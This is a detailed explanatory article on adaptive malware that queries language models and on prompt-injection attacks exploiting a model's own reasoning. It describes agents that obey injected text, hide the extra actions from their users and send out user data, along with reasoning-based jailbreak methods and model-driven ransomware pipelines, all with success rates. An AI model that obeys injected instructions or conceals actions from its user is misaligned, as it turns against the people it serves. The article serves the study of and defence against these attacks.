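# Adaptive attack payloads that exploit the target model's own reasoning

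## What is an adaptive payload, and how does it differ from fixed-script malware?

The payload of a cyberattack is the part that does the harm. An adaptive payload uses a language model at run time to tailor the attack to its surroundings, reword it or conceal it. A language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that produces text in response to text. In fixed-script malware, which is the ordinary kind, the author writes every step before release, and each copy carries out those steps on whatever machine it reaches.

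Adaptive payloads are recent. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), attacks that slip instructions into the text a model processes emerged in September 2022. Malware that calls on a model while running came later. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) described the first such families that Google's analysts had identified.

Malware is software that works against the interests of the person whose machine runs it. Rutgers University's *What Malware Is* breaks it down by function. An exploit uses a flaw in a system, called a vulnerability, to make the system do something its designers never intended. Propagation is the malware's spread to other systems. The payload is what the malware does, such as stealing or encrypting files. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another across a network without anyone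 having to click on anything. In attacks on AI systems, the payload can be text rather than a program, such as a few sentences in an email, provided that a model reads them and has the means to act on them.

Defenders have long recognised malware by its signature. *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an attack signature as a distinctive pattern that defenders can search for or match to previously identified attacks. It can be a sequence of bytes in a file or a characteristic phrase in a message. Matching signatures is quick and uses few resources, but it requires someone to have already identified the attack or a similar one.

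### Encoded and generated logic

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, distinguish the two kinds of malware by when the attack's logic is created. Traditional worms run on "encoded logic", chains of exploits that the worm's author assembled in advance and that stop working when the target differs from what the author assumed. A worm with a language model could run on "generated logic". It would examine each target machine, use the model to devise an attack for it, and revise the plan when an attempt failed.

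WannaCry, the ransomware worm of May 2017, shows what encoded logic can and cannot do. It infected more than 300,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded roughly $300 in bitcoin from each victim. It spread through one exploit, EternalBlue, which targeted a Windows file-sharing protocol. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploit, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked it a month earlier. Every copy of WannaCry followed the same routine. It tried to reach a particular nonsense web address. If nothing answered, it encrypted the computer's files, then looked for other machines with the same flaw and copied itself to them.

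Because the routine never varied, a single countermeasure worked against every copy. Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, and EternalBlue did not work on computers that had installed it. When the security firm Kryptos Logic tried to infect a Windows XP machine in its laboratory, the payload failed to load or the operating system crashed, and the worm had no alternative method. On the first day of the outbreak, the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the nonsense address, so that it began to respond, and the spread stalled about seven hours after it had started. A version without that check appeared a few days later, but a person had to produce it, so fixed-script malware adapts only as fast as its authors release new versions.

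Fixed-script malware can still hold more than one plan and change its appearance. Some worms carry several exploits, but Guan and colleagues point out that the developers choose all of them at design time. Polymorphic malware changes its code from copy to copy while keeping the same function. It existed before language models, and in that older kind the developer also wrote the rules for the changes.

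A model can also generate bad logic. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) put a small language model on ordinary hardware in charge of a remote-access tool, without a cloud service or human operator. The model sustained the full cycle of observing, deciding and acting, but it completed only 10.9% of the tasks it attempted. It succeeded when it needed only one inference to get from an observation to the result. It failed systematically when it had to recover from an error, which is the ability that is supposed to set adaptive payloads apart. The paper argues that a success rate of one in ten can be enough for a process that costs almost nothing to repeat across thousands of machines. That seems right for indiscriminate attacks, but much less so for an attack on a single target.

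### Models, agents and injected instructions

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The text it can take into account at one time is its context window. In a typical product, the window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents the software has fetched, and the model's own output so far. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning becomes part of the context window and influences everything the model generates afterward.

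An agent is a language model that can take actions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output and includes the results in the next prompt. The most important output here is the tool call, in which the model names a function and supplies its inputs, for example to search a mailbox, open a page or run a command. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the context window, where the model uses it to choose the next step. If a user asks an agent to deal with the morning's email, everyone who sent one of those emails can therefore put text in front of the model while it is deciding what to do.

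Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that neither its developer nor its user authorised. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives an example of indirect injection. A recruiter has a model score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is both the user and the victim. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, because it only continues the text.

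A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. People often use the word interchangeably with "prompt injection", but Brodt and colleagues distinguish the two by analogy with a break-in. In their usage, injection gets the attacker's instructions into the context window, and jailbreaking then gets the model past its trained refusals. They use "jailbreak" slightly more broadly than NIST, which limits the term in its glossary to attacks by the system's own user, although the same document lists jailbreaking among the techniques an indirect injection may use.

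The distinction matters in practice because many injections need no jailbreak. An email assistant routinely forwards messages and opens files. If the attacker wants only that, they have no refusal to overcome, and a model that turns down every request for dangerous information may still forward the message.

### Where the adapting model sits

Talk of "AI malware" runs together four arrangements, which differ in where the model sits and whom it works for.

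An attacker can use a language model to write malware before releasing it. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security firm Huntress investigated. On 3 June 2026, the intruder logged in with stolen credentials and ran a one-off script, evidently written by a language model, that mapped the organisation's users and computers. The script still contained a placeholder for a server's name. No antivirus company could have had a signature for it, because nobody had seen it before. But once it was running, the script was as fixed as WannaCry, so it counts as fixed-script malware regardless of how it was written.

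Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) and found only 12 of them on customers' machines. The team concluded that AI changes how malicious code is written, not how it executes. That conclusion is sound for the 12 samples, which include ransomware that a model probably helped to write and conventional malware behind AI-themed lures. But Unit 42 describes none of them as querying a model while running, so the conclusion can't be assumed to hold for malware that does.

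Other malware carries a request instead of finished code, sends it to a remotely hosted model, and runs whatever comes back. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that has Google's Gemini rewrite its source code, works this way. The attacker gets a capable model without making the malware larger, but the model's provider can cut off access. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (2025) notes that such malware becomes fragile once the provider revokes the access keys built into it.

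An attacker can avoid depending on a model provider by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on a compromised machine. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm from the University of Toronto does this. No company can see or refuse the requests, but the model has to fit on the hardware the attacker captures, which rules out the largest models.

Finally, the attacker may bring no model and instead use the victim's own assistant, which already has access to the victim's files, accounts and tools. Brodt and colleagues use the term "promptware" for input that exploits an application's model to carry out malicious activity with the application's permissions. This is the only arrangement in which the attacker uses the target model in the strict sense, because the assistant under attack also does the reasoning that carries out the attack. A model on the attacker's computer,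 at a remote service or on a captured machine is a tool for attacking something else.

In borderline cases, the useful test is who owned the model before the attack. QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer that Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in real operations, is conventional malware, but it uses AI command-line tools already installed on the infected computer to search for more secrets. In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied similar malware that relies on whatever language model the victim has installed. Both count as recruitment because the model belonged to the victim. Using the victim's model is convenient for the attacker, but the result is less certain. Oesch and colleagues note that the malware cannot control which model it finds, and that a model with robust refusals may block the attempt, while a version whose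 makers have removed the refusals would not.

An attack can use the victim's model and still follow a fixed script. An attacker who knows the target application can work out each step in advance and write it into the injected text, and Brodt and colleagues say that many attackers do. Their table lists thirty-six incidents and studies. In only one, a demonstration from August 2024, does the injected text make the model probe its surroundings to decide what to do next. The others may still depend on the model to interpret and carry out instructions, but a person planned the steps.

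### What a recruited model can do for an attacker

A model under an attacker's influence can perform three services for the attacker, and a single attack may use any combination of them.

Tailoring means fitting the attack to its surroundings. An attacker might plant instructions on a website without knowing which AI applications will visit. Brodt and colleagues describe how the model in a visiting application could examine the files, tools and stored data it can access and infer what to attempt. The attacker supplies an aim, and the model works out the steps using information about the victim's system that the attacker never had.

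Rewording changes an attack's form while keeping its function. Attackers can reword both program code and ordinary prose, mainly to evade defences that look for known patterns. David C warns developers against using filters that block known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction so that the filter misses it and the model still follows it.

Concealment means hiding the attack from the person who could stop it. An agent that has followed an injected instruction can leave the extra action out of its report to the user. NIST observes that indirect injections often disturb a model's behaviour in ways "that may not be obvious to the end user", and cites demonstrations in which a system suppressed certain sources of information or summarised them wrongly. Concealment exploits the user's trust in the assistant, unlike rewording, which gets an attack past a filter.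 Ordinary malware also hides, but it cannot write the user a reassuring account of the work done.

### The two kinds compared

| | Fixed script | Adaptive payload |
|---|---|---|
| The environment differs from what the attacker expected | The step fails, and the script has only the alternatives its author included. | The model can try something else, though a weak model may repeat the same mistake. |
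| What an analyst can find | The attack's full logic, in the file itself. | The request to the model, often an access key, and logs of what the model did. The steps themselves may be missing from the file. |
| What stops it | A patch for the flaw it exploits, a signature, or a weakness common to all copies. | Cutting off the model where someone else hosts it, detecting harmful behaviour, or limiting what the victim's assistant may do. |

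Adaptive malware can still leave analysts useful evidence. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, SentinelOne researchers Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro (2025) found that this kind of malware tends to carry its prompts and access keys in plain form, and they used both to find samples nobody had noticed before. Generated code may leave less evidence. Oesch and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which the code a remote model returned existed only in the computer's memory, not on disk. Behaviour is harder to hide, at least for weak models. In *Tiny Enough to Break In*, the model's dead ends and repeated commands were plainly visible in the machine's execution logs.

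How defenders can stop an adaptive payload depends heavily on where its model runs. If the malware needs a remote model, its requests have to pass through the provider's systems, and *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes catching them there. An organisation would plant documents with hidden identifiers among its files, and the AI provider would block any upload that contained an identifier. The scheme requires the provider's cooperation and doesn't work against a model running on a captured machine, where defenders have to rely on patching, isolating parts of the network and watching for suspicious behaviour.

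When an attack uses the victim's own assistant, defenders have no outside model to cut off, and the victim presumably wants to keep using the assistant. David C recommends limiting the damage in advance. He shares a rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger is allowed to do, however persuasive the email.

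## Why can a model's own reasoning be turned to an attacker's purpose?

An assistant should have fewer privileges while it reads a stranger's email because it can't reliably tell the stranger's words from its user's. This limitation comes from the form in which a language model receives its input.

### One stream of text

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. When a website looks up a customer in a database, the programmer can send the command and the customer's name separately. The database determines what the command will do before it processes the name, so it treats any commands within the name as plain text. Programs that join the two into one string are open to an attack called SQL injection, but programmers can reliably prevent it by sending them separately.

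A language model has no separate channel for commands. It receives everything in its context window, including its own earlier reasoning, as one sequence of tokens and runs the same calculation over all of it. The software around the model inserts markers, called role tags, to show where the user's message begins or where a tool's output ends. These tags are also tokens. They influence the calculation, as the words around them do, but they cannot stop a sentence in a web page from having the effect it would have in the user's message. The model has to infer from tags, content and position which text to obey.

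Role tags began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recall that an early model might respond to a question with another question, since that was a plausible continuation. Users got answers by formatting their text like a conversation transcript. Developers later replaced these improvised speaker labels with formal tags and added roles as they needed them, such as chain of thought and tool output, and models' security now depends on these tags.

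### A ranking that the model has to learn

Model developers rank the roles in an "instruction hierarchy". The system message has the highest priority, followed by the developer who built the application, the user, and finally tool output, which the model should use as information but never follow as instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), OpenAI's account of a model it trained to find prompt injections, presents this ranking as a way to stop both direct and indirect injection.

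A model learns the instruction hierarchy from training examples, in which developers reward it for prioritising the higher-ranking instruction. The ranking therefore holds only as far as the model generalises from those examples, and an attacker can search for inputs unlike any of them. An operating system also ranks its users, but it enforces the ranking. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks the program's identity against stored permissions, and the wording of the request has no effect on the result.

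Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could resist a command hidden in a web page. It could recognise that the text came from a web page and ignore the command, however the attacker phrased it. Or it could recognise the phrasing from similar attacks in its training. Only the first protects against new attacks. The second also makes the model less useful to legitimate users, because a model that learns to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will treat its own user's requests the same way.

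To test whether models track where text came from, Ye and colleagues took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different role tags in turn. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag around a token from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The team then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave tokens in the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the team removed every tag, and 85% when they tagged the entire conversation as a user's message. The style of the text had the same internal effect as the tag, and outweighed the tag when the two conflicted.

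The result was similar for tool output, which is how an agent receives a malicious web page. Across four models, text written like a user's message still registered as 76–88% user text under a tool-output tag. Text in a system message also registered less as system text the later it appeared, which may explain why long system messages lose their authority.

### Text that a model takes for its own thoughts

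This confusion is especially useful to an attacker when it involves the chain of thought. A model may scrutinise what a user tells it, but it reasons in order to act on the conclusions. If it mistakes outside text for its own reasoning, it can trust that text in the same way.

Ye and colleagues tested this with text that imitated the target model's reasoning and ended with the conclusion that a harmful request was acceptable. Without the imitation, six OpenAI models complied with 0–4% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. With it, compliance exceeded 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the three GPT-5 models. The team also gave agents a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets. An ordinary injected command succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding imitated reasoning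 raised the success rate to 56–70%.

Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones, in 60% of cases compared with 63%. But when the team kept the argument and removed the features of the model's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The imitation scored higher as reasoning on the probe than the model's genuine reasoning did, at 79% compared with 68%. Probe readings taken before the model generated anything also predicted success. Attempts with the lowest readings succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 90% for those with the highest.

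The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style causes the failure, at least for imitated reasoning. For ordinary injections against agents, attack success rose from 2% to 70% as the probe reading increased, but the team varied how the injected command was framed, which could affect more than which speaker the model attributes the command to. They also ran the probes on only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so applying the explanation to the largest commercial systems is an extrapolation.

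Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found the same attack by training an automated attacker against other models in simulated settings. They reported in July 2026 that it had learned to write text resembling a target's chain of thought. In the case they describe, the attacker controlled a single search result. The target read it, referred to the imitation as its own earlier reasoning, and ran a command that sent simulated user data to the attacker. The attacker produced simpler attacks early in training and this kind only later. Wallace and colleagues say it works reliably against a wide range of models, and they credit Ye and colleagues with discovering it concurrently. Two groups finding it independently suggests that the weakness isn't limited to one experiment, though both worked largely on OpenAI's models.

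Other models may differ. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tested injected thoughts on reasoning agents and found that both baseline vulnerability and the effect of marking the injected text as thinking varied between models. Larger models are apparently not safer. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), they were less robust than smaller ones when the experimenters inserted short irrelevant thoughts into their reasoning. But the experimenters could write directly into the chain of thought, while someone attacking through a web page has to rely on the model's confusion about roles.

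### Steering the reasoning that a model does itself

An attacker can also let the model write its own reasoning and influence its direction. Two jailbreaks do this in different ways against reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering.

The first makes the model reason at length about something harmless before it deals with a harmful request. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an attacking model induced the target to do this, often for more than five minutes, and revised its attempts based on the target's replies. On 100 requests from HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. It also reached 100% against four other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1.

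The researchers attribute the result to "refusal dilution". In Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, they found a pattern of activity that controls refusal. Suppressing this pattern raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. As the harmless reasoning grew longer, the pattern weakened for harmful requests, and the model gave less weight to the harmful words relative to the rest of the prompt. Disabling the components that showed this shift in weight most clearly weakened the pattern more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen components.

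The internal evidence is strong for Qwen3-14B, but outsiders can't inspect the commercial models this way. The attack's success also probably depends on its repeated revisions as well as on the length of the reasoning. A pilot experiment without the attack comes closer to isolating length. An open model called s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues cut its reasoning short, 51% at its natural length and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. Nolan (2025), in *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, mistakenly reported these figures as the attack's success rates. When Zhao and colleagues ran the attack on GPT-5-mini at three settings for reasoning effort, it succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. With 50 requests per setting, the highest and lowest figures differ by only four requests,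 so the test shows no clear effect of effort.

The second jailbreak, *AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; ACL, July 2026), tries to stop the target model from starting to reason about safety. It uses a small model that rarely refuses requests to attack much stronger models. The small model steers the target towards planning how to carry out the task. If the target refuses and gives reasons, the small model uses those reasons in its next attempt. The team tested the attack on o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 154 requests from three benchmarks, allowing up to ten attempts per request.

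When the attacking model scored the results, every request eventually succeeded. Success rates were 88–100% when scored by GPT-4o, depending on the model and benchmark, and 62–96% when scored by LLaMA Guard, a classifier for unsafe text. Much of the difference arose because the answers were often structured outlines rather than the finished product the benchmark had requested. When Zhao and colleagues ran AutoRAN for comparison, using its original settings, they measured much lower rates of 47% on o4-mini and 5% on Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer model than the one Liang and colleagues had attacked. The reported success rate "approaching 100%" is therefore an upper bound that depends on the judge and the target model.

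Liang and colleagues' data support only a modest version of their conclusion that visible reasoning is a critical weakness. They argue that when a model explains a refusal, the attacker learns what to fix. But when they hid the targets' reasoning, attack success on HarmBench fell only from 100% to 96% for o4-mini and from 92% to 86% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly all the attacks on o3 had worked on the first attempt, before there was any refusal to learn from.

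Their other explanation is that the attack makes the model work on the task instead of deliberating about safety. To test this, they took the opening of a model's reasoning about a plainly worded harmful request and the opening of its reasoning about the attack version, then measured how likely each opening was in both contexts. Under attack, the cautious opening became much less likely and the task-focused one much more likely. But the model had originally produced each opening in one of those contexts, so a shift in that direction was almost bound to appear. They ran the test on ten requests to a small open model, not on the commercial targets.

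Training Qwen3-8B on AutoRAN's output cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 6% and 10% for the narrative styles in the training data, but the rate stayed between 86% and 92% for new styles. A strict system message reduced the success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 96% to 8%, but raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests from 9.6% to 22.1%.

In both of these jailbreaks, the attacker is the user and wants a forbidden answer. Neither experiment shows that an email or web page could redirect an agent's reasoning in the same way.

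### Does reasoning make models safer?

There is a good argument that reasoning should make a model harder to attack. A model that answers immediately has little chance to compare a request with its rules, whereas one that reasons first can recall the relevant rule, notice a conflict and decide what to do. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks in the study. When the rules were unambiguous, as in arithmetic problems with a misleading insertion, more reasoning drove the attacks' success rate towards zero in most cases. The same happened in most settings when the model answered a question using a website that contained injected instructions. Human red-teamers needed an average of 11 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest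 level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

Other studies have also found that reasoning can help models resist injected instructions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve open models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions when it could reason for 100 tokens and about 75% when it could reason for 16,000. *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought* (2025) had models reason in a structured, defensive way about the reference material they received, which made most of them more robust to injections.

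These results depend on conditions that an attacker may be able to remove. Wu and colleagues explicitly told their models to ignore instructions in the data, so longer reasoning gave the models more chance to apply that rule. Zaremba and colleagues state that their approach assumes a model can separate data from instructions, an ability that Ye and colleagues found to be unreliable. If a model mistakes injected text for its own earlier reasoning, it can still reach the wrong conclusion however long it reasons.

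Extra reasoning also helps more when the rules are clear. In Zaremba and colleagues' study, it gave little protection when an attacking model could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer obviously broke a policy. Wu and colleagues likewise found that robustness to harmful requests stayed roughly flat as models reasoned more. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking and AutoRAN both involve such requests, so their success does not contradict the gains on unambiguous tasks.

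The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a failure. When Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment and examined the reasoning as well as the final answer, they got the opposite result. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of injection tests without malicious content in the reasoning fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to under 20% at 16,000. Their explanation is that if each token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, given the text so far, then the chance that a chain of *L* tokens contains a harmful one is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. If *p* is one in ten thousand, that minimum is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

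This does no damage if the model later rejects the bad thought and nobody else sees it. But many agents call tools while they are still reasoning. They can send a file or run a command before reaching the final answer, and rejecting the thought afterward doesn't undo the action.

Measurements of whether reasoning makes agents more vulnerable are mixed. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), turning on thinking in Qwen-Flash made nearly all the tested attacks more successful. The success rate of one ordinary type of injection rose from 33% to 66% in banking tasks. The paper interprets this to mean that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the injected task but not at detecting the attack. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that do not reason, and found that attacks succeeded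 on average 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. The results varied much more by type of attack, with the reasoning models doing up to 32 percentage points worse on some and about 30 points better on others.

Reasoning can make even the same model more vulnerable in some cases and less vulnerable in others. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported the share of attack attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards, comparing the same models with thinking on and off. The attackers had adapted their injections through earlier interaction with models.

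| Model and setting | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 6.21% | 7.14% |
| Opus 4.8, web browsing | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 6.04% | 2.25% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.41% | 0.56% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.39% | 0.54% |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 4.30% | 3.70% |

Turning on thinking cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in browsing. For Opus 5, it made little difference. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 improved robustness far more than turning thinking on or off, so developers can't rely on extra reasoning to make up for a model's poor resistance to injections.

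*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, because the model can then apply its rules to that input. Models that are already robust would therefore gain the most. This hypothesis could reconcile some of these results. The split in Opus 4.8 would fit it if training had prepared the model better for injections in code than for those on web pages, but Anthropic does not explain the split. Opus 5 is a weak test of the hypothesis because it has little room left to improve.

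The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in an agent's eventual behaviour was already fixed when the agent read an injection. Turning on thinking reduced that share by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.46), so part of the decision had moved into the reasoning. Longer output alone did not explain the change. The result is consistent with the agent weighing the injected instruction against its user's, although the study did not test that explanation causally. Most of the runs that ended in compliance had discussed the injection early in their reasoning, as had nearly half of those that resisted, so an agent can notice an attack, consider it and still carry it out.

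## What malware that uses language models has been found so far?

Researchers have found only a handful of malicious programs that query a language model while running, and attackers have used only some of them against real victims. The oldest known sample is probably MalTerminal, which Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelOne found through its embedded keys and prompts. Its operator chooses between ransomware and a remote-control program, and OpenAI's GPT-4 writes the code. MalTerminal relies on a part of OpenAI's service that the company retired in November 2023, so it presumably dates from before then. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

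### The first cases of 2025

In early June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, which has Gemini rewrite its source code. The program runs a decoy installer to hide its activity and tries to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders. It uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, which runs on Google's servers, only to disguise itself. One variant was meant to have the model rewrite its entire source code every hour, with each new version able to request the next.

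In the samples Google examined, the author had disabled PROMPTFLUX's self-update function and limited its requests to Gemini. Google concluded that the program was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's network or device. Google disabled the accounts and other assets associated with it, and no harm is known. The filenames suggest a criminal after money, but Google has not linked the program to any particular group. Each rewrite has to preserve both the malware and its ability to rewrite itself, so one bad answer from the model could produce a copy that doesn't work or can't rewrite itself again.

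LAMEHUG was the first case with real targets. According to The Hacker News (2025), Ukraine's government computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports on 10 July 2025 of suspicious emails to executive government authorities, sent from a compromised account by someone impersonating ministry officials. A week later, CERT-UA published *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). Its parent agency, the state communications service SSSCIP, then published an English version, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). When someone opens the attachment, LAMEHUG records basic facts about the computer, gathers office documents, PDFs and text files from the user's main folders, and sends them to the attackers.

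CERT-UA linked the emails with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks LAMEHUG as PROMPTSTEAL, attributes the malware to APT28 without that qualification. LAMEHUG was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation. It used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which it reached through the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens.

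The model played a small part in the attack. LAMEHUG sent it fixed descriptions of what to collect, then ran the Windows commands it returned without checking them. The descriptions contained nothing about the particular computer, so the model could not tailor the attack to it. A competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance, but leaving them out of the file meant that an analyst or antivirus program examining it would not find them.

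Neither SSSCIP nor Google says how many machines LAMEHUG infected or describes any stolen documents, so the extent of the harm is unknown. Google saw later samples that were more heavily disguised and communicated with the operators in a different way, so the developers evidently thought the malware was worth improving.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a popular open-source tool for building software. On 26 August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of it on npm, the JavaScript package registry. Malware in these versions stole credentials and posted them to public GitHub repositories. It also looked for command-line AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the victim's computer and prompted any it found to search for more secrets.

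Google Threat Intelligence Group's description of QUIETVAULT closely matches the Nx malware, though it does not name Nx. QUIETVAULT steals GitHub and npm tokens and uploads them to a public GitHub repository, along with whatever the AI tools find.

An AI tool can open a file and judge whether it contains something valuable, whereas an ordinary stealer searches for a list of likely names and patterns. But QUIETVAULT's conventional code took the tokens without using a model, so the theft would have succeeded without the AI search. Google does not say how much that search added. Posting the results publicly made the harm worse because anyone who found a repository could copy the credentials.

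### PromptLock and Ransomware 3.0

In the same week, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. It had found samples on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan. *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, from New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, identifies PromptLock as a proof of concept that the school's researchers built and ESET initially mistook for an active threat.

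*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a language model can run a ransomware attack from start to finish without a human operator. The researchers' program contains task descriptions in ordinary English instead of finished malicious code. It sends each description to a model, runs the script the model returns, and sends back the log so that the model can check whether the script worked. If the script failed, the program uses the model's comments in the next attempt.

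The attack has four phases. The program first surveys the computer and lists the user's files. The model then picks out the sensitive ones and tries to read them. Next, it chooses whether to encrypt, upload or destroy those files, and writes the code to do it. Finally, it writes a ransom note that refers to the victim's data.

People still did much of the planning. The researchers fixed the order of the phases, described each task and limited the model to three kinds of payload. Their request for encryption code included an outline of the algorithm, and the program had a built-in way to upload files in case the model's script failed. They also assumed the attacker had already got the program running on the victim's machine. The prototype cannot spread, gain higher privileges or evade security software.

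Raz and colleagues ran OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on their own server, partly because a commercial provider would have blocked the requests. They tested the program on a Windows PC, a Linux company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. Each machine held 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive.

| Measurement | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
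|---|---|---|
| Share of files found in the first survey | 98% | 98% |
| Share of sensitive files identified | 63% | 69% |
| Share of targeted files on which the payload worked | 90% | 96% |
| Share of runs in which the model extracted file contents, by machine | 90–100% | 10–40% |
| Successful encryption runs in which the code followed the standard | 1 of 8 | All |

The models almost always chose the payload that the researchers considered right for the machine: uploading private files from the PC, encrypting files on the company server and destroying files on the controller. The one exception was a run where the smaller model chose both uploading and encryption for the server. Both models were much worse at recognising sensitive files on the controller, where they identified only 38% and 48% of them. A configuration file that keeps a machine running safely doesn't look private, and the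 model may have to read it to see why it matters.

Some of the reported figures conflict. Raz and colleagues count target selection as successful if the model finds all ten sensitive files, and report that the larger model succeeded in 90–100% of runs. They also report that it found only 69% of the files on average, so both figures can't be right. They say uploading worked in 65% of runs, but their results for the individual models, 70% and 50%, average 60%. The file-by-file figures are a safer measure of how well the models chose targets.

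The larger model scored low on extracting file contents because it often refused to open files containing personal information, not because it lacked the skill. It readily listed files and wrote encryption code. The researchers used no jailbreak, and they gave the model each task separately, so it never saw the whole plan. In one run that they examined closely, the model refused to read the files, but the program still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive ones, and the refusal only made the ransom note less personal.

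The smaller model refused less often but made more mistakes. Its code contained small errors in seven of its eight successful encryption runs. An attacker could usually adjust the decryption program to account for them, but some errors of this kind could weaken the encryption or leave the files unrecoverable even if the victim paid.

No two scripts in the experiments were identical, even when the request was the same. The attack also left a smaller trace than conventional ransomware, which is often detectable because it reads and rewrites large amounts of data. When the researchers monitored a run on the company server, they saw little disk or processor activity, and network traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes per second. The clearest pattern was the exchange of messages with the model.

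The trace was faint mainly because the program touched so few files. An attacker who wanted to shut down a whole company would have to encrypt far more, and the activity would grow with the number of files. The monitoring also missed the writes that overwrote the victim's files, because the researchers tracked only the 15 most frequent types of request to the operating system. One monitored run shows that the attack can be quiet, but the prototype never had to get past security software designed to catch it.

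### From HONESTCUE to Dolphin X

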